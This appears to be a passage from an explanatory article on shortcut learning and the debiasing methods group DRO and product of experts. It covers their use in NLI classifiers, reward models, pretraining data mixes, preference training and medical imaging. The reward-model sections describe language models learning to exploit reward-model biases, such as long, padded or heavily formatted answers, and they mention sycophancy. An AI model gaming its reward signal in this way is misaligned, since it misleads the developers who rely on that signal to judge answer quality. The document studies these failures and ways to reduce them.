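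$$\text{PS} = P(\text{label after adding the cue} = y \mid \text{cue absent, label} \ne y, \text{context})$$

Averaging over contexts gives one value of each for a cue and a label.

One of their examples, labelled "contradiction", has the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis "The differential will not grow". Suppose ten equally likely words could replace "not", and nine of them, such as "also" and "soon", remove the contradiction, while "never" preserves it. The PN of "not" in this context is then 0.9.

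PS is also high in this context, because adding "not" to "The differential will grow" creates a contradiction. Adding "not" doesn't have this effect in other contexts. With the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor", for example, "The actor is rich" and "The actor is not rich" are both neutral. Averaged over many sentence pairs, "not" has a high PN and a low PS for contradiction, whereas both are close to zero for the director's name.

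Joshi, Pan and He say that word overlap also has a high probability of necessity (PN), because replacing a shared word with anything but a synonym usually means the premise no longer entails the hypothesis. They define a cue as spurious to the degree that its probability of sufficiency (PS) falls below one. Nearly every word is spurious by that definition, and they concede that it may be too strict for language.

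If a cue is necessary, removing it from the network's features should reduce accuracy. One test used RoBERTa-large and a method that repeatedly finds the direction a linear probe uses and deletes it from the features. After about 300 rounds, the probe could no longer detect overlap well, and accuracy on the shortcut-conflicting examples had also fallen sharply. Deleting an irrelevant cue, the mark "!!", had little effect on accuracy. This mark had been added to a quarter of the hypotheses, 90% of them neutral.

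Joshi, Pan and He then measured how readable the two cues were after different kinds of training:

| Training | Overlap, compression | Overlap, probe accuracy | "!!", compression | "!!", probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.5 | 90.5% | 47.6 | 100.0% |
| Subsampled groups | 3.6 | 91.5% | 10.2 | 97.7% |
| PoE | 4.2 | 91.3% | 42.9 | 99.9% |
| Focal loss | 3.9 | 88.3% | 48.5 | 100.0% |

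Overlap remained readable after every method, as expected for a necessary cue. The "!!" mark was also expected to become harder to read, but only subsampling had a large effect. PoE reduced the mark's compression slightly, and the focal loss did not reduce it. Even after subsampling, a probe could detect the mark 97.7% of the time, so none of these methods removed it from the network.

Overlap stays in the features because the task requires it. But the task requires it equally under PoE and subsampling, so this does not explain why overlap is easier to decode after PoE training. The reason may be an overconfident bias-only model, which causes the main model to learn to count the shortcut against the answer it suggests. To do this, the main model has to detect the shortcut. A probe can decode the shortcut whether the final layer uses it for or against a label, so probing does not show which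 way it is used.

Testing whether a model treats word overlap as sufficient for an "entailment" answer requires pairs with high overlap and a different label, and writing such pairs for HANS introduces other features. Joshi, Pan and He compared the non-entailment half of HANS with non-entailment pairs from MultiNLI in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words occur in the premise. BERT scored 12.9% on the HANS pairs and 82.5% on the MultiNLI pairs, while RoBERTa-large scored 56.2% and 93.6%. HANS contains constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as passives and adverbs like "probably", so some failures may be due to poor knowledge of these constructions as well as reliance on overlap.

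### Shortcuts that nobody listed

Debiasing can miss shortcuts that the groups or the bias-only model don't cover, as it did with the unlabelled digit colour in Biased MNIST. In *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) evaluated three debiasing strategies for language understanding and found that debiasing can even increase a network's reliance on hidden shortcuts.

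An extra cue in the cow-and-camel problem shows how this can happen. Suppose one agency took most of the cow photographs and another took most of the camels, and each prints its logo in the corner. The logo points to the correct animal in 93% of the photographs, independently of the other features given the label. Its log-odds are 2.59, so with $l$ for the logo, ERM learns

$$2.94\,s + 2.20\,c + 2.59\,l$$

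When any two of the three features agree, they determine the answer regardless of the third. Swapping the logo therefore changes the answer only when the background and the outline disagree, which happens in 14% of the training photographs.

Suppose someone knows about the background but not the logo. Group DRO with background groups, or PoE with an exact model of the background, removes the first term and leaves $2.20\,c + 2.59\,l$, so the logo decides every answer. On new photographs where neither the background nor the logo is related to the animal, the ERM network would be right 70% of the time and the debiased network 50%. If the groups or the bias-only model also covered the logo, only the outline would remain, and accuracy would be 90%.

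## Use in language models, reward models and medical imaging

Group DRO and PoE began as methods for training classifiers, and researchers have since adapted both to language models. There they still use PoE to counter shortcuts, but they mostly use group DRO to train a model that does well on every group. These groups are sources of text, nationalities or levels of difficulty.

### Reward models and their shortcuts

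A reward model scores a language model's answers. To build one, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask people which answer they prefer, and train a network to give the preferred answer a higher score. If $r(x, y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the usual model of preferences is

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

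Training a reward model maximises the probability it assigns to the human choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a language model then generates answers and learns to produce those that the reward model scores highly.

A reward model classifies pairs of answers, and it can learn shortcuts as other classifiers do. The best-known shortcut is length. In open preference datasets, people chose the longer answer in 56–63% of pairs, according to earlier figures cited in *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026). Reward models turn this mild imbalance into a strong correlation between length and score. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists other surface features that can affect the score, including the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold text.

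Shortcuts do more damage in a reward model than in an ordinary classifier. An image classifier that relies on the background fails only on photographs with a misleading background, but a language model trained on a flawed reward model learns to produce the answers that the reward model scores too highly, such as long answers that contain no extra information.

Preference data alone may not reveal the flaw either. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain assumptions, ratings from several annotators can identify the features they all care about. But if every annotator favours long answers, length is one of those features, and the method cannot separate it from quality.

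### A second expert for length

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, applied PoE to this problem. Each pair has only two possible outcomes, so multiplying two models' probabilities amounts to adding their score differences. With $r_m$ for the main reward model and $r_b$ for the bias-only one, standard PoE gives

$$\hat{P} = \sigma\big(r_m(x, y_1) - r_m(x, y_2) + r_b(x, y_1) - r_b(x, y_2)\big)$$

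Suppose people choose the longer answer 60% of the time. A bias-only model that knows only length would score the longer answer $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$ higher, and the main model would then gain nothing by favouring length itself. (The formula that Shen and colleagues print takes the logarithm of each score, which is impossible for negative scores, so their exact implementation is unclear.)

Shen and colleagues' bias-only model is a language model with 560 million parameters, compared with 7 billion in the main model. It reads the whole answer and is not given the length as a separate input. They steer it towards simple cues by keeping it small, using a higher learning rate and adding random noise to the numbers that represent each word, which obscures the text's meaning but not its length. They train both models together on Anthropic's dataset of preferences for helpful and harmless answers,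 and use only the main model for reinforcement learning.

The table shows the correlation between score and length for three starting models, and how much longer the language model's answers became during reinforcement learning.

| Starting model | Correlation, ordinary | Correlation, PoE | Added length, ordinary | Added length, PoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.39 | 0.30 | 2% | 1% |
| LLaMA | 0.28 | 0.22 | 7% | 4% |
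| Alpaca | 0.18 | 0.15 | 34% | 14% |

PoE removed more than half of the added length for Alpaca, but most of the correlation between score and length remained. Some of that correlation may be legitimate, since a longer answer can be more helpful. In human comparisons that counted a tie as half a win, the PoE version of Alpaca won 57.5% against the version with an ordinary reward model and 54.2% against the model before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning with the ordinary reward model may have made the answers slightly worse, but Shen and colleagues collected human judgements on only a limited number of answers.

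The second, bias-only model probably learned more than length. In a test with BLOOMZ models of four sizes, its accuracy on preference pairs was always within a percentage point of the main model's, and at the largest size it was 66.7% against 67.5%. Judging by the open datasets, always choosing the longer answer would give roughly 56–63%. The larger bias-only models had probably learned part of what makes an answer good. Sanh and colleagues had the same problem when their weak learners were too strong.

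Later methods keep the separate model of the shortcut but do not multiply its predictions with the main model's. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), one model learns to predict the reward from length, and the reward model's loss includes the absolute correlation between its scores and those predictions. Training alternates between the two models every eight steps. The first model has to fit the shape of the length effect well because a linear correlation of zero does not rule out a nonlinear dependence.

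Other approaches have also reduced the correlation between length and reward score only slightly. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.533 for an ordinary reward model and 0.468 for its own method, the lowest of all the methods it compares.

### Group DRO for the mix of pretraining data

Developers pretrain language models on text from many sources and have to decide how much of each to include. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used group DRO to choose the proportions. A group is a source of text, such as Wikipedia, GitHub or a collection of web pages, and their main dataset, The Pile, has 22 of them. The procedure has three steps:

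1. Train a small reference model on the default mix.
2. Train a second small model with group DRO, giving more weight to the sources where its loss exceeds the reference model's by the most. Average the weights over the whole run.
3. Sample a new dataset in these proportions and train the large model on it in the ordinary way.

The objective in the second step is

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{\alpha} \sum_{i} \alpha_i \big[ L_i(\theta) - L_i(\theta_{\text{ref}}) \big]$$

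where $\alpha_i$ is the weight of source $i$ and $L_i$ is the average loss per token on it. (In practice, Xie and colleagues replace negative differences on individual tokens with zero.) Subtracting the reference loss keeps text that is hard for any model from attracting too much weight, like the constant that Słowik and Bottou suggested subtracting from each group's loss. When Xie and colleagues used only the second model's loss, downstream accuracy was lower.

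The weights for the new mix came from small models with 280 million parameters. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on this mix raised average accuracy on five question-answering and word-prediction tasks by 6.5 points. The large model reached the baseline's final accuracy after 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. Finding the weights took 8% of the computation needed to train the large model.

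The weight on general web pages rose from 11% to 61%, while the weight on biomedical papers from PubMed Central fell from 11% to 0.5%. The loss still fell on all 22 sources. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model needs few examples of very predictable or very unpredictable text, and that what it learns from the sources in between carries over to the rest.

Group DRO did not scale well in these experiments. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained with group DRO had a higher loss than an ordinary model on every source. The data weights it produced still helped the large model, but less than those from the 280-million-parameter run. On a second dataset with only eight sources, one round of the procedure brought no clear gain in accuracy, and a second round matched proportions that other researchers had tuned on the test tasks. DoReMi is therefore good evidence for using group DRO to find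 data weights, but weaker evidence for using it to train a large language model directly.

### Groups of people and groups of problems

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, brought group DRO to preference training. They build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the preference pairs themselves. DPO treats

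$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

as the score of an answer, where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before preference training and $\beta$ is a constant. The group version minimises the highest DPO loss over the groups, using nearly the same alternating updates as Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm. A group can be a set of people with similar preferences, or a topic or type of task. Unlike standard group DRO, the method adds the group's identity to the prompt, so the model can give different groups different answers.

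In the main experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a small language model, with a variant of DPO that uses a squared loss. The groups were survey respondents from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each question, the preferred answer was the most popular one in the group's country, and the rejected answer was a random alternative. Over five runs, the group-robust version had lower worst-group loss and higher worst-group accuracy than the ordinary version. It put more weight on the two countries where the model had been least accurate before preference training.

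In simulations where two groups had equal amounts of data but different distributions of answers, weighting by group size had no effect, while the worst-case objective still reduced the worst group's loss. Ramesh and colleagues expect the objective to bring little benefit when the groups are balanced and equally difficult, and they warn that it can lower average performance.

They abbreviate their method to GRPO, which more often stands for group relative policy optimisation. In that reinforcement learning algorithm, a "group" is a set of answers to one prompt, and the model learns from how each answer's reward compares with the set's average. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, combined this algorithm with group DRO. They group problems by how often at least one of the model's eight attempts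 succeeds, and give more weight to groups with a high loss. Problems change groups as the model improves.

On models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, this raised the share of problems solved within eight attempts by 9.7%, 13.1% and 9.0% relative to the baseline. A second version kept the weights equal but gave some bins more attempts than others, without changing the total number of attempts, and gained about as much. Both versions work without hand-labelled groups, but they don't target shortcuts, and a problem that the model solves for the wrong reason counts as solved.

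*RobustDebias* (2026) compares several forms of DRO for reducing social stereotypes in language models. A version that uses demographic groups did best on gender for BERT in one setting, but it did not consistently do best on other models.

### Substitution and overcorrection

The main studies of shortcuts in post-training and reward models from 2025 and 2026 use techniques other than group DRO and PoE, though Ravuru and Srivastava's UNMASK still treats PoE as a standard baseline for text classifiers.

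In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted shortcuts in the training data for three common methods: supervised fine-tuning and two preference methods, DPO and KTO. They tested neither group DRO nor PoE. In one dataset, for example, the preferred answers contained an irrelevant date but the rejected ones did not. Each shortcut affected either 10% or 90% of the examples. Across nine datasets and three sizes of Llama model, they trained 162 models.

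Supervised fine-tuning usually did better on questions about a document, with accuracies of about 40–48% against 30–34% for the preference methods. The preference methods did better on arithmetic. More contamination often lowered accuracy, but in some arithmetic tests it made little difference or helped. These comparisons can't separate robustness from general skill, because every condition includes a planted shortcut. A method that scores higher at both levels of contamination may suit the task better rather than be more robust.

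Correcting a known shortcut can also go too far. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on correct answers to school mathematics problems, each in a concise version of about 170 words and a padded one of about 480. An older model gave the padded answers higher scores. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, gave them lower scores, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Similarly, the PoE classifier with doubled log-odds learned to treat the background as evidence against the animal associated with it.

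A correction can also shift the problem to another shortcut. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, with and without a penalty on length. They ran each setting four times:

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence that the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
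| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, reinforcement learning left confidence and trivia accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the shift. Lamparth and colleagues attribute the shift to the correlation between the two shortcuts. Expressions of doubt make answers longer, and reward models score them lower, so a model trained to be brief drops them first. The experiment does not distinguish this from a simpler possibility, that shorter answers give the model less text in which to work out the facts.

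The debiased classifier that stopped relying on the background and started relying on the photo agency's logo failed in a similar way. Reinforcement learning makes such a failure harder to detect, because the trained model produces answers unlike those used to test the reward model. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can always distinguish a successful correction from substitution or overcorrection, even if the true quality of every answer is known. Their proof keeps the reward model, correction and test answers fixed and varies the language model from which training starts. The test scores are therefore identical, but the results of training range from success to harm.

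They also tested a published correction for length on five reward models. It cut the average correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled the answers to all prompts. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the five corrected models tended to score shorter answers higher, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before. The correlation within a prompt matters more, because a language model's answers are compared with other answers to the same prompt.

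They recommend using the corrected reward model to train or to select answers, then measuring both true quality and other likely shortcuts, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts). They surveyed 30 published works on such corrections, and none reports all of this. Their own experiments use a length penalty, score recalibration and a method that deletes a direction from the network's features, but not group DRO or PoE. For the PoE result, Shen and colleagues measured the length and quality of the final answers but not their confidence or sycophancy, so they could not have noticed such a substitution.

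The most recent of these studies, from September 2026, also uses weighted training examples. Wang, Donoway and Murfet estimated how giving more weight to each preference pair would change a reward model's losses on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of the answers. The correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted than the wrong one in the easy part of RM-Bench (shortcut-aligned examples), and the wrong answer is longer or more heavily formatted in the hard part (shortcut-conflicting examples). They then chose weights to raise the loss on the easy part and lower it on the hard part. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a reward model with 9 billion parameters, averaged over five runs.

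| Training | Easy | Same style | Hard | RM-Bench average | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Weights from 3 parts of RM-Bench | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Weights from 15 parts | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

The first set of weights raised accuracy by 14.2 points on the hard part and lowered it by 14.0 on the easy part. The gap shrank from 45 points to 17, so the model relied much less on style, but it did not become more accurate overall. The finer weights, which also separate topics such as code and chat, raised average accuracy by 1.7 points. Both sets of weights lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2, which is the more independent check because RM-Bench supplied the targets.

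This method needs labelled parts of a benchmark, much as group DRO needs groups, but it computes the weights once instead of adjusting them during training. The obvious comparison would be group DRO or simple balancing on pairs grouped by whether the preferred answer is the longer one. Wang and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include either of these or PoE.

### Corrections that do not travel between hospitals

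Networks can infer a patient's age, sex and race from a chest X-ray and may use them as shortcuts when diagnosing disease. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 networks on X-rays from a Boston hospital. The study covered four diagnostic tasks, four ways of grouping patients and six training methods, including ERM, group DRO and resampling, but not PoE. They tested the networks on X-rays from five other collections in the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

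The study measured fairness by the gap in missed-disease rates between two groups. For an enlarged heart, networks trained with ERM had a gap of about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. On the Boston data, group DRO and some other methods could close this gap with little loss of overall diagnostic performance.

The correction often failed to carry over to other hospitals. Diagnostic performance in Boston predicted performance elsewhere well, but fairness did not transfer as reliably. For each of 16 combinations of task and patient grouping, Yang and colleagues correlated the networks' fairness gaps in Boston with their gaps on the outside data. The correlation was negative in five combinations and positive but below 0.5 in three more. The correlations ranged from 0.98 for fluid around the lungs, grouped by age, to −0.50 for collapsed lung, grouped by sex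 and race. Where the correlation was negative, choosing the network that was fairest in Boston tended to give other hospitals a less fair one.

One reason is that a change of hospital can affect groups differently. A network trained with ERM on Stanford data wrongly classified sick men and women as healthy at almost the same rate when tested on Stanford patients. On the Boston data, that error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men. This shift occurred within the groups, and group DRO does not cover such shifts.

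Choosing networks whose features contained the least information about the patient's group gave smaller gaps between groups on outside data than choosing the networks with the smallest gaps in Boston. The method with the smallest average gap on outside data trains the features so that a second network cannot recover the group from them. Group DRO's loss has no term that removes this information. This difference may not matter for a model that will stay in one hospital, and removing the information can also be risky, since age or sex can be medically relevant.

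Newer and larger models still have this problem. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found that a leading vision-language model missed disease more often in female, younger and Black patients across five public X-ray collections, and that the gaps were larger than those of radiologists.

### Evidence of use in deployed systems

All the results above come from research experiments. None of these studies describes a deployed language model, reward model or medical product trained with group DRO or PoE. Researchers at Google DeepMind helped write the DoReMi paper, and Panaganti and colleagues work at Tencent, but neither paper reports that a product uses its method. Companies publish few details of their training, so some may use these methods without reporting it.

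The available evidence suggests that developers use other techniques in practice. According to Wang and colleagues, the industry usually addresses shortcuts in reward models by collecting more preference pairs and discarding those that show the unwanted pattern. In their main example, the developers selected 26 million pairs from a pool of 40 million. Xie and colleagues note that the developers of Google's GLaM chose their mix of pretraining data by its effect on downstream tasks, and that Google reused the dataset for a later model, PaLM.

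In medicine, Yang and colleagues advise against deploying their own networks without careful local testing. They also note that, as of 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration did not require developers to validate clinical AI models on outside data. A developer could therefore correct a model with group DRO, confirm the result at one hospital and sell it to others without checking whether the correction still worked there.
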